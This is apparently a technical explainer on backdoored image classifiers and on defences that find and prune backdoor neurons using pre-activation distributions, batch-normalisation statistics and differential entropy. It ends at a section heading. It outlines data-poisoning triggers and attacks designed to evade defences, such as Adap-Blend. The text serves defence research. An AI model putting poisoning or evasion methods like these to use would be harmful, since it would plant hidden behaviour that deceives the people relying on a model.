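# Finding and disabling backdoor neurons through pre-activation distributions and batch-normalisation statistics

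## What is a backdoor neuron, and what can a defender see?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a neural network during training. The finished model classifies ordinary inputs about as well as a clean model, but when an input carries a pattern chosen by the attacker (the trigger), the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Attackers usually poison the training data by adding a small share of images that carry both the trigger and a false label, and the model learns the rule from these images during ordinary training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that this works outside the laboratory. They trained a traffic-sign detector on poisoned images, then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

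The attack is practical because many people have a cloud service train their model, download a ready-made network, or train on public images that strangers collected. Testing the model on held-out images does not reveal the backdoor, since none of those images carries the trigger. When Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to mistake one digit for another in images with the trigger, its error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and sometimes below it.

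The hidden rule in such a network often depends on a few neurons. A defender who finds and removes them may disable the backdoor and leave the rest of the model more or less intact. The main difficulty is finding them without knowing the trigger.

### A 3×3 patch on CIFAR-10

For example, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, built a backdoor using CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. They pasted a random 3×3 pattern, which covers 9 of an image's 1,024 pixels, onto 10% of the training images (about 4,500 of 45,000) and changed the label of each to class 0, airplane. They then trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, in the normal way.

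The poisoning rate ρ is the share of the training set that carries the trigger; here ρ = 0.1. Inputs with the trigger are called poisoned, and those without it are called benign.

Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of benign test images that the model classifies correctly, here 93.86%. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label, here 100%. Zheng and colleagues leave airplanes out of the ASR, because a triggered airplane that the model calls an airplane is not evidence of a backdoor. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, instead define the rate over the whole test set. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are airplanes, so under that definition a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10%.

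ASR alone can't show whether a defence has repaired the model. If a defence makes the network call every patched frog a truck, the ASR falls to zero but the frogs are still misclassified. True-label recovery is the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly after the defence. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, calls this robust accuracy, and *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) calls it source inference accuracy. Zheng and colleagues judge their defences only by ACC and ASR, so their results don't show whether patched frogs are classified as frogs again.

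### Other triggers

The patch is the crudest of triggers. Later attackers made theirs harder to see or gave every image a different one, and some set out to hide the effect inside the network as well. These attacks recur in tests of defences, mostly under their short names:

- BadNets is the patch attack of Gu and colleagues. In the all-to-one form (A2O) every triggered image goes to a single class, as in the CIFAR-10 case. In the all-to-all form (A2A) a triggered image of class i goes to class i + 1, so the model still has to recognise what the image shows.
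- Blended, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), mixes a pattern into the whole image. With a random pattern, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate above 97%.
- CLA is the clean-label attack of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. The poisoned images keep plausible labels, but the attacker makes them hard to classify, so that the model leans on the trigger.
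- Refool, from *Reflection Backdoor* (2020), uses natural-looking reflections, like those on glass.
- In *WaNet* (2021) the trigger is a small, smooth warping of the image.
- IAB, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), relies on a generator that makes a separate trigger for each image. A trigger made for one image does not work on another.
- SSBA, from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), also varies the trigger from image to image and keeps it invisible.
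- DFST, from *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020), has no fixed pixel pattern. The trigger is an abstract feature, and extra rounds of training stop the model from settling on a simpler cue.
- Adap-Blend, from *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), weakens the link between trigger and label during training and varies how the trigger appears, so that poisoned and clean images no longer fall into separate groups inside the network.

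### Inside one convolutional block

A network like ResNet-18 consists largely of one block repeated many times: a convolution, then batch normalisation, then a simple nonlinear function.

A convolutional layer slides each filter, a small grid of weights, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The resulting map of numbers is one output channel. In the backdoor literature, a "neuron" is usually one such channel, or a single unit in a fully connected layer. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, count 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18 against 11 million weights, so searching over neurons takes much less computation than searching over weights.

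Batch normalisation (BN) then brings each channel to a standard scale. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to make training faster and more stable. For a value x in a given channel, the output is

$$y = \gamma \cdot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns a scale γ and a shift β for each channel, which let it undo the normalisation where that helps. Setting γ to the standard deviation and β to the mean restores the original values.

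During training, μ and σ² come from the current mini-batch, the small group of images that the network processes in one step. With a batch of 128 images and a 32×32 map, each channel has 131,072 values. Computing exact statistics for the whole training set would require a full pass over the data after every update, because each update changes the weights and therefore every channel's values. The training algorithm must also account for the normalisation when it calculates how to change the weights. Otherwise, as Ioffe and Szegedy describe, a training step raises a neuron's bias, the normalisation subtracts the increase, the loss stays the same, and the bias keeps growing. In their early experiments, models diverged when the statistics were computed outside the training step.

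At inference, when the trained model is in use, the layer normalises with a stored mean and variance, which it averaged over the mini-batches of training. If it used batch statistics instead, the label of one image would depend on the other images in its batch. Because the stored values are fixed, BN multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another.

The stored statistics are computed from all the training data, including the patched images, so a defender who receives only the finished network still has a small numerical record of the poisoned data. BN statistics-based pruning (BNP), one of the two methods that Zheng and colleagues propose, uses this record.

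The last step in the block is usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron's value before this step is its pre-activation. Since a channel is a whole map, Zheng and colleagues use the largest value in the map as the pre-activation for a given image. They measure before ReLU because it would cut off the negative part of the distribution and distort its shape.

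### Backdoor sensitivity

Which neurons count as backdoor neurons? Zheng and colleagues answer by removal. They first define a backdoor loss, the model's average error on triggered images when the true labels are the standard:

$$L_{bd}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[D_{CE}\big(y, F(\delta(x))\big)\right]$$

F is the network, δ(x) is the image x with the trigger added, y is the true label, and D_CE is the cross-entropy, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. The sensitivity of neuron k in layer l is the amount by which this loss falls when the neuron goes:

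$$\alpha(F, l, k) = L_{bd}(F) - L_{bd}(F_{-(l,k)})$$

The second term is the loss after pruning the neuron, which means setting its weights to zero. As an invented example, suppose the backdoored model gives "frog" a probability of 0.001 on an image of a frog with the trigger patch, so the loss is about 6.9. If pruning one neuron raises the probability to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.1 and that neuron's α for the image is 6.8. A neuron unrelated to the trigger has an α near zero, and one that mainly helps to recognise frogs can have a negative α. The backdoor neurons are those with α above some positive threshold τ.

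So the label is a matter of degree and depends on the choice of τ. Some neurons, called hybrid neurons, serve both normal classification and the backdoor, and removing one can reduce clean accuracy. The measure also tests only one neuron at a time. If two neurons carry the backdoor and either is enough alone, each may have a small α even though removing both would end the attack. Zheng and colleagues assume that an infected model has at least one neuron above the threshold, and point out that every pruning defence relies on this assumption.

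A defender cannot compute α because the formula contains δ, and without the trigger the defender has no triggered images on which to measure the loss. Having the poisoned training set does not solve this, because the poisoned images are unmarked and usually mislabelled.

The same four researchers had met this obstacle earlier in 2022. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defined the trigger-activated change of a neuron as the average distance between its output with the trigger and without it, and said that this cannot serve as a defence. Researchers can calculate both quantities only because they planted the backdoor themselves, so the two serve as a reference for checking other signs.

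Some defenders try to reconstruct the trigger first. Li and colleagues' repair method depends on such an estimate, whereas *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reconstructs the changes that the trigger causes inside the network. Wu and Wang warn that triggers are harder to reconstruct when they look natural or differ from image to image.

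### Two kinds of defender

What a defender can measure depends on what they have access to. In one setting, they have the training set but cannot tell which images are poisoned. They train a model on it, expecting the model to contain a backdoor, then look for neurons that react unusually to part of the data. Entropy-based pruning (EP), the other method of Zheng and colleagues, works in this setting.

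In the other setting, the defender receives a trained model but not its training data. They have a few hundred benign images of their own. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Zheng and colleagues, they have 500, equal to 1% of the size of the training set. Li and colleagues note that a set this small can't train an accurate model from scratch, so the defender has to repair the model they received. BNP applies in this setting.

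The settings also differ in how much power the attacker may have had. An attacker who supplies only data can only poison it, while one who supplies the model may have controlled all of training. The threat model in *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) even allows the attacker to set weights by hand. Zheng and colleagues test only data-poisoning attacks.

Both defenders can look inside the network and, if they set aside some benign images, measure clean accuracy, but neither can measure ASR. A defender who prunes neurons one at a time can therefore see how much each removal lowers clean accuracy, but can't tell when the backdoor is gone.

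### How earlier defences chose their suspects

The first clue came from an attack study, in which Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present. To test whether these neurons mattered, they multiplied the neurons' input weights by 100 and then retrained the final layers on Swedish signs. The multiplication lowered accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 30.8%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 59.4%.

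Liu and colleagues used the observation to build a defence that removes neurons that are dormant on clean images. They ran clean images through the network, recorded the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and pruned from the least active upwards until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% on face recognition, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. However, the attacks weakened only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. They also built an attack that defeats this pruning by forcing clean and triggered inputs to use the same neurons, so they added a round of retraining on clean data after the pruning.

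Recent retests suggest that a backdoor can share neurons with normal processing without any special effort by the attacker. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) covers clean-label attacks on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. Pruning the least active neurons left attack success unchanged in three of the combinations of dataset and network, and the largest fall in the others was 28 points, with a standard error of 27. The paper's explanation is that a clean-label trigger ends up in neurons that already do normal work. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) argues similarly that, in attacks with more than one target class, the model has to recognise the original class before it can give the false one, so the two kinds of processing overlap.

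Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, looked for large activations instead of small ones. They compared several ways to summarise a neuron's activation map and found that its largest value, the ℓ∞ norm, rose most when they added the trigger. Pruning neurons with a high ℓ∞ norm in a German traffic-sign classifier cut attack success from 81.6% to 48.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

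Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), the method of Wu and Wang, uses the idea that a backdoor neuron that is inactive on clean images may become active when its weights change slightly. It searches for the small relative changes to weights and biases that most reduce accuracy on clean images. Under the same limit on the size of the changes, backdoored networks made more errors than a network without a backdoor, and most of the misclassified images were assigned to the attacker's target class, although none carried a trigger. ANP then learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each neuron, chosen so that the network stays accurate with and without the changes, and prunes the neurons whose value ends up below a threshold. In networks with BN, the changes are applied to γ and β instead, because normalisation cancels any constant that multiplies all of a neuron's weights.

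With 500 clean images and six attacks on CIFAR-10, ANP lowered attack success by 96 points on average and clean accuracy by 1.5. It did far worse in *TARE* (2026), which pruned as much as possible while losing no more than two points of accuracy on the defender's own images. Average attack success was still 51% afterwards, and ANP cleared the backdoor in only 3 of 14 cases. With the original method's fixed threshold, two of eight trials ended in collapse. The attack was different, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but the gap between the two thresholds is a problem for a defender who has to choose one without being able to measure attack success.

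Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP), from the earlier paper by Zheng and colleagues, needs no images. A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. A neuron that detects a tiny patch should react strongly to a small change, so its constant should be high. BN at inference is only a multiplication and an addition, so CLP merges it with the convolution and calculates an upper bound on each neuron's constant from the merged weights. It then prunes every neuron whose bound is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average for its layer. On a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, the bound correlated strongly with the trigger-activated change. However, a neuron can also be sensitive for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and the weights alone do not separate the two cases. The same researchers' later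 methods, EP and BNP, instead use the values that neurons take on actual images.

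## Why do poisoned inputs change a neuron's pre-activations?

A trigger can change a network's answer only by changing the values inside the network. The first layer is the easiest place to see how. A neuron there computes a weighted sum of pixels, so if the attacker adds a fixed pattern p to an image x, the sum becomes

$$w \cdot (x + p) = w \cdot x + w \cdot p$$

Only the first term varies from image to image, so the pattern shifts the neuron's pre-activation by the same amount in every poisoned image. The shift is large when the neuron's weights match the pattern. A pasted patch replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so a 3×3 filter lying exactly over a 3×3 patch returns the same value whatever the rest of the image shows.

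In the CIFAR-10 case, about 4,500 training images carry the patch and the label "airplane", whatever else they show. Training tends to strengthen the path from a patch-sensitive neuron to the airplane output, because doing so lowers the loss on all of these images. Later layers combine many neurons through nonlinear functions, so the shift there is no longer an exact constant. Li and colleagues still observe that different triggered images push the activations of an internal layer in a similar direction.

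### The mixture assumption

Zheng and colleagues express this as an assumption about every neuron. On a training set with poisoning rate ρ, the pre-activation φ of a neuron follows a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, or bell curves:

$$\phi \sim (1-\rho)\,N(\mu, \sigma^2) + \rho\,N(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma^2)$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the neuron's pre-activations on benign images, and μ̂ and σ̂² are the same statistics on images with the trigger. In a benign neuron, the two means differ by less than some small ε, and so do the two variances. In a backdoor neuron, the means differ by much more than ε. The assumption sets no condition on the variances of backdoor neurons.

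The definition of a backdoor neuron concerns how the loss changes when someone removes the neuron, whereas the mixture describes the values the neuron takes. Zheng and colleagues assume that both criteria pick out the same neurons. This assumption could fail, for example if a neuron reacted strongly to the patch but later layers did not use its output. They base the assumption on observation rather than a derivation, and write that "our methods work only when this assumption holds".

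The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the two means:

$$m = (1-\rho)\mu + \rho\hat\mu$$

For the variance, note that a distribution with mean μ and variance σ² has an average squared value of σ² + μ². The average squared value of the mixture is therefore (1−ρ)(σ² + μ²) + ρ(σ̂² + μ̂²). Subtracting m² and collecting terms gives

$$s^2 = (1-\rho)\sigma^2 + \rho\hat\sigma^2 + \rho(1-\rho)(\hat\mu - \mu)^2$$

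The first two terms together are the average spread within the two groups. The last term grows with the square of the distance between the groups.

In an invented example, a backdoor neuron's pre-activations follow N(0, 1) on benign images and N(6, 1) on poisoned ones, and 10% of the images are poisoned (ρ = 10%). The mean of the mixture is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 36 = 4.24, more than four times the variance on benign images alone. A benign neuron that follows N(0, 1) on both kinds of image keeps a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

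The two groups in this example hardly overlap. Of the 40,500 benign and 4,500 poisoned images, about 55 benign images and all but 6 of the poisoned ones would have pre-activations above 3. If only 1% of the images were poisoned, the poisoned values would be just as far from the benign ones, but the overall mean would fall to 0.06 and the variance to 1.36. How much poisoning changes the overall mean and variance therefore depends on the poisoning rate as well as on the neuron.

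### Why the largest value, and why before ReLU?

In theory, the pre-activations of a wide network with random initial weights should be close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, because each is a sum of many weakly dependent terms. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so Zheng and colleagues treat the Gaussian as an approximation in trained networks.

Even the approximation would fail after ReLU, which would set half the values of any neuron centred on zero to exactly zero. A search for neurons with unusually shaped distributions would then flag benign and backdoor neurons alike.

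Taking the largest value in the channel's map works well for small triggers, because a patch in one corner affects only a few positions. If the patch raises one position of a 32×32 map by 6, the map's average rises by only 6/1,024, or about 0.006, while its maximum can rise by as much as 6.

The drawback is that the largest of many Gaussian values is not Gaussian. With 1,024 independent draws from N(0, 1), the largest is about 3.2 on average, and its distribution has a longer tail on the right. Values at neighbouring positions in a real map are not independent, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

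Normal image content can cause a larger departure. Suppose a neuron detects frogs, with values around 6 for frogs and around 0 for everything else. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images are frogs, so its distribution would look the same as that of the backdoor neuron in the example. The mixture assumption excludes this case by requiring the benign values to form a single bell curve, but training a classifier doesn't ensure that they do.

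### Observations in trained networks

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a benign neuron and a backdoor neuron from a backdoored ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images with and without the trigger. The two pre-activation distributions nearly coincide in the benign neuron but are clearly separated in the backdoor neuron. The researchers selected these neurons as typical examples, so the comparison can't show how many others fit the pattern.

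Li and colleagues checked whether an unusual patch would shift some neurons' pre-activations even in a network without a backdoor. They plotted the pre-activations of a neuron in the second-to-last layer of two ResNet-18 classifiers, one clean and one backdoored, with the same patch on the images. The patch barely changed the distribution in the clean classifier.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) made a wider comparison in *UNIT*, a paper on capping large activations. They trained one clean ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and eleven backdoored ones. The attacks included patches, image-wide filters, reflections, warping and triggers that differ for every image. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes to its output, to find the 1% of neurons in each network's twelfth layer that mattered most for poisoned inputs. They then ran 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images through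 each network and reduced the selected neurons' activations to a few dimensions for plotting. The poisoned images had clearly larger activations in all eleven backdoored networks, but were indistinguishable from the clean images in the clean network.

Neurons chosen for their importance on poisoned inputs are more likely to react to the trigger, so the comparison with the clean network matters a great deal. Cheng and colleagues tested the clean network only with the BadNets patch. An Instagram-style filter or a reflection changes the whole image and might shift some neurons in a clean network too, so the comparison is convincing for the patch but less so for the image-wide triggers.

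In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) found a similar shift outside image recognition. They trained two copies of a four-layer malware classifier, one on clean data and one on data with a trigger that makes malware look harmless. In each layer they selected the 20% of neurons with the highest backdoor sensitivity, measured by the same removal test that Zheng and colleagues use to define backdoor neurons. Adding the trigger to malware samples shifted these neurons' activations substantially in the backdoored model but not in the clean one, and the gap grew from layer to layer.

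This is the most direct support for the link between removal and shift because of how the neurons were chosen. It shows that neurons that matter for the backdoor shift, but other neurons may shift without mattering for it. *UNIT* and *PBP* both measure activations after the nonlinear function, so their results support the existence of a shift but not the Gaussian shape of the two groups.

### A whole layer or a single neuron?

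Earlier researchers also used differences between clean and poisoned activations, but they looked at all the neurons in a layer together. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) builds on the fact that a backdoored network can give the same label for different reasons. The network may label both a real airplane and a patched frog "airplane", but the airplane activates airplane features, while the frog activates frog features together with the trigger. The method reduces the dimensionality of the last hidden layer's activations, then splits them into two clusters with k-means. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two clusters whether or not the data are poisoned, so the defender needs a further test to decide whether the split indicates poisoning.

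*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) instead looks for the direction in which the activations of one class vary most. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), the defender subtracts the class average from each image's activations and scores the image by how far the result extends along this direction. Poisoned images tend to score high because they share a feature that the others lack. In the original experiments, removing the high-scoring images and retraining brought the error on triggered images to within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data.

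Both methods flag suspect training images, and the defender must then train a new model without them. Zheng and colleagues look for suspect neurons in every layer and repair the existing network by pruning them.

A trigger's effect can also be easier to detect in a single neuron than across a whole layer. Suppose a layer has 512 independent neurons, each with a variance of 1, and the trigger shifts only one of them, by 6. The typical distance between the activations of two benign images is √(2 × 512) = 32, and between a benign and a poisoned image it is √(1,024 + 36) ≈ 32.6. These distances differ by less than 2%, although the affected neuron alone separates the two groups almost perfectly.

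Whole-layer methods fail in practice when the difference between clean and poisoned images is small or the attacker hides it. In the 2021 overview's example, a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves the two groups poorly separated. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) adds that an attacker who knows about this type of defence can design an attack that violates its assumption. Adap-Blend is such an attack, but Cheng and colleagues found that it still left a visible shift in the most important 1% of neurons.

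They also tried to remove the shift by training networks with a BadNets backdoor and a penalty on the squared difference between clean and triggered activations in every layer. With the strongest penalty, the difference fell from 0.1108 to 0.0015, while attack success stayed at 100% and clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.4%. Capping the neurons' activations still reduced attack success to 0.9%, which suggests that the backdoor still depended on unusually high activations.

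These results do not guarantee that a defender can find the affected neurons. Cheng and colleagues needed poisoned images to select them, and their plots combine a small group of neurons instead of showing each one separately. The penalty experiment also measures an absolute difference, which shrinks if the network scales down all its activations, but for the mixture, the distance between the groups matters only relative to their spread. Cheng and colleagues' defence worked less well against NARCISSUS and COMBAT, two recent attacks that keep the original labels, so they suspect that these attacks produce extremely subtle differences.

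### Does the shift cause the misclassification?

A shift in a neuron's pre-activations could be a by-product of the misclassification. When a network classifies a frog as an airplane, the neurons that represent airplanes will probably have high values, whatever caused the mistake. To show that the shift helps cause the mistake, one has to change the shift and see whether the classification changes too.

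In *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation*, the journal version of their 2023 paper, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about this change in pre-activations for a very simple network. It has one hidden layer with batch normalisation, no nonlinear function, and two outputs. The two classes, −1 and +1, are equally likely, and their inputs follow Gaussian distributions centred on −μ and +μ, with the same variance σ² in every direction. The attacker wants the network to classify inputs from class −1 as +1. The trigger moves the centre of class −1 from −μ to −μ + ε, and the triggered inputs have variance σ_b².

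Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean, so changing that mean for triggered inputs can cancel the shift. In the simplest case the trigger does not alter the spread (σ_b = σ). A neuron with weights w and stored mean m then needs the new mean m + w·ε. Li and colleagues move gradually between the two settings. Let t = 1 stand for the original network and t = 0 for the full correction. The probability that a triggered input receives its true label works out as

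$$P(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{A - tB}{s}\right)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value lies below z, and s is a constant. A is the network's average margin in favour of the true class on clean inputs from class −1, which is positive if the network classifies more than half of them correctly. A − B is the same margin on triggered inputs in the original network, which is negative if the attack succeeds more than half the time. If both conditions hold, B is positive, so P falls as t rises. With invented values of A = 2, B = 5 and s = 1, the true-label recovery is 0.1% in the original network, 50% at t = 0.4 and 97.7% after the full correction.

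The full theorem also covers triggers that reduce the spread. It assumes that each class has an error rate below one half, that the attack succeeds more than half the time, and that σ_b is no larger than σ. Li and colleagues consider the last condition realistic because a patch replaces varied pixels with fixed ones and an additive pattern leaves the variance unchanged. Under these conditions, true-label recovery rises steadily as the triggered distribution approaches the clean one. When the two distributions match, recovery equals the network's accuracy on clean inputs from the source class.

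The proof is harder to apply to a deep network. Its variable t moves all the neurons together, so it doesn't show how much any single neuron contributes. Without a nonlinear function, the whole network is linear, and a shift in the hidden layer passes straight through to the output. But a ResNet-18 has ReLUs between its layers, and Li and colleagues expect its activations to be non-Gaussian. Correcting neurons one by one also differs from correcting the layer as a whole, because two neurons can each have the right distribution and still take high values together on the wrong images.

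For deep networks, the evidence comes from measurements on trained models. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* calculates, for each class, the shortest single vector that sends every clean image to that class when added to the activations just before the final layer. In CIFAR-10 networks with six different backdoors, the vector for the attacker's class was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the average over classes. In a clean network, the shortest vector was only 1.48 standard deviations below the average. The vector for the attacker's class also closely resembled the average change that the real trigger caused. Backdoor training therefore produces a network in which an unusually small shift, the same for every image, is enough to misclassify clean images.

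Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, tested the effect of removing the shift. They applied seven attacks to three combinations of dataset and network, producing 21 backdoored models. For each model, they took 100 images with and without the known trigger and calculated the average difference in activations at five depths. They then subtracted this difference from the activations of triggered images at one depth and ran the rest of the network as usual. With a BadNets backdoor in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, true-label recovery rose from 5.3% to 91.7%, compared with a clean accuracy of 91.8%. At the best depth, recovery came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 models. The largest gap was 13.4 points, for the input-aware attack on traffic signs.

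This is strong evidence that the shift causes the misclassification, because the researchers changed neither the weights nor the images. But the subtracted vector covers the whole layer, so the experiment does not show whether a few neurons cause most of the effect.

Recovery also depends heavily on depth. For the warping attack WaNet in the same 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, the correction recovered only 13% and 7% of labels at the first two depths but 90% at the third. For the input-aware attack, it recovered less than 23% at the first four depths and 88% at the last, so the attack's image-specific triggers seem to produce a common shift only late in the network. For Blended, recovery fell from 93% at the first depth to 51% at the last. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that late layers have already discarded some of the image's content, which subtracting the shift cannot restore.

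## How does differential entropy reveal a backdoor neuron?

A defender who has the poisoned training set can run it through the network and record every neuron's values. In the invented example, a benign neuron's values form one bell curve, while a backdoor neuron's values form a large group around 0 and a small one around 6. The difference is visible on a plot, but a ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons, too many to check by eye, so the defender needs a number that captures the shape of each distribution. Zheng and colleagues use differential entropy for this.

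### Entropy and the bell curve

Differential entropy is a measure of how widely a continuous quantity spreads. For a quantity with probability density p, it is

$$h = -\int p(z)\,\ln p(z)\,dz$$

Differential entropy, h, is the average of −ln p(z), which is high where values are rare and low where they are concentrated. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the values are spread evenly over an interval of width w, their density is 1/w and h = ln w. h is therefore 0 nats for a width of 1 and −2.30 nats for a width of 0.1, so differential entropy can be negative. Adding a constant to every value leaves h unchanged, and multiplying every value by a adds ln|a| to h.

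A Gaussian with variance s² has an entropy of ½ ln(2πe·s²), which is 1.419 nats when the variance is 1. No other distribution with the same variance has a higher entropy. To prove this, take any density p with mean m and variance s², and let g be the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t,

$$\int p \ln\frac{g}{p}\,dz \;\le\; \int p\left(\frac{g}{p} - 1\right)dz \;\le\; 1 - 1 = 0$$

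Splitting the logarithm on the left turns this into

$$h(p) \;\le\; -\int p \ln g \,dz = \tfrac12\ln(2\pi s^2) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[(z-m)^2]}{2s^2} = \tfrac12 \ln(2\pi e\, s^2)$$

The last step works because the average of (z − m)² under p is s² by definition. The bound therefore depends on p only through its variance, and the entropy of p equals the bound only if p is the Gaussian.

If every neuron has a variance of 1, each one's differential entropy is at most 1.419 nats, and the further its distribution is from a bell curve, the lower its entropy.

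### Why the values must be standardised

Without a common variance, the comparison points the wrong way. The entropy of two groups that do not overlap is the average entropy within the groups plus the uncertainty about which group a value belongs to. In the example, each group has a variance of 1 and so an entropy of 1.419. With 90% of images in one group and 10% in the other, the uncertainty about the group is

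$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$$

The total is 1.744 nats, and the slight overlap between the groups lowers it by 0.002. The benign neuron's entropy is 1.419 nats. A defender who pruned the neurons with the lowest raw entropy would therefore remove the benign neuron before the backdoor neuron. They would also prune harmless neurons whose pre-activations have a small spread, since a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an entropy of −0.88 nats.

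Standardising means subtracting the neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The backdoor neuron's variance over the whole training set is 4.24, so its standard deviation is 2.059, and the division lowers its entropy by ln 2.059 = 0.722:

$$1.419 + 0.325 - 0.722 \approx 1.02$$

The benign neuron's entropy stays at 1.419, so the backdoor neuron now correctly has the lower entropy. After the division, 90% of the backdoor neuron's values lie in a narrow peak around −0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.49, and the other 10% lie around 2.62, with almost none in between. A Gaussian with the same variance would spread its values much more evenly.

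The entropy falls slowly at first as the groups move apart. If the poisoned group lay at 3 instead of 6, the groups would overlap considerably and the standardised entropy would be 1.36, close to the ceiling. With the poisoned group at 10, it would be 0.59. A neuron that the trigger pushes down to −6 has the same entropy as one it pushes up to 6.

Zheng and colleagues state as a corollary that, after standardisation, every backdoor neuron has a lower entropy than every benign neuron, and no neuron's entropy exceeds the Gaussian's. Their printed formula subtracts μ and divides by σ, which their mixture assumption uses for the mean and standard deviation of the benign images alone. Standardising with these statistics would break the method. In the example they are 0 and 1, so the values would not change, and the backdoor neuron would keep its entropy of about 1.74. The defender also couldn't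 calculate them without knowing which images are benign. But the paper's introduction describes scaling the whole distribution to unit variance, so the intended statistics must be those of the mixed training set.

### The procedure

EP has five steps:

1. The defender trains a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. They run the training images through the finished network and record each neuron's pre-activation for each image.
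3. They standardise each neuron's values with the mean and standard deviation over all the images.
4. They estimate the entropy of each neuron's standardised values.
5. They prune the neurons whose entropy is unusually low for their layer.

With 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the second step produces about 216 million numbers. The calculation treats each neuron separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

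The third step also cancels the fixed scaling and shift that batch normalisation applies at inference, except in a channel with a negative scale γ. Multiplying by a negative number turns the smallest value in the map into the largest, so for such a channel it matters whether the defender records the values before or after normalisation.

The fourth step needs an estimator, since the defender has a list of values and not a density. The paper doesn't name one. The documentation of BackdoorBench's *defense.ep*, a separate implementation of EP, describes calculating the entropy for each normalisation layer and then pruning with a mask, but it specifies no estimator either. The simplest choice is a histogram. If the bins have width Δ and a share pᵢ of the values falls into bin i, the density there is roughly pᵢ/Δ, and the estimate is

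$$\hat h = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \ln \Delta$$

If every neuron has the same bin width, the second term is constant and the defender can leave it out. With bins 0.1 wide, the sum alone is about 3.72 for the benign neuron and 3.32 for the backdoor neuron, so the gap is still 0.40.

Dividing each neuron's own range into a fixed number of bins is riskier. In a sample of 45,000 images, the benign neuron's standardised values would span about 8.2 units and the backdoor neuron's about 6.6, so the backdoor neuron would have narrower bins and a larger sum. If the defender left out ln Δ, the entropy gap between the two neurons would shrink from 0.40 to about 0.18.

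The published entropy plots suggest that Zheng and colleagues also used a histogram and left out the constant. The plotted entropies range from roughly 4.6 to 5.5, far above the maximum of 1.419 nats for standardised values. A Gaussian neuron would score about 5.4 with natural logarithms and bins 0.02 wide, or with base-2 logarithms and bins 0.1 wide. Neither choice would change the ranking of the neurons.

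Random error in the entropy estimate is much smaller than the gap in the example. For a Gaussian neuron, it is about 0.003 nats with 45,000 images and 0.03 nats with 500.

### Low entropy without a backdoor

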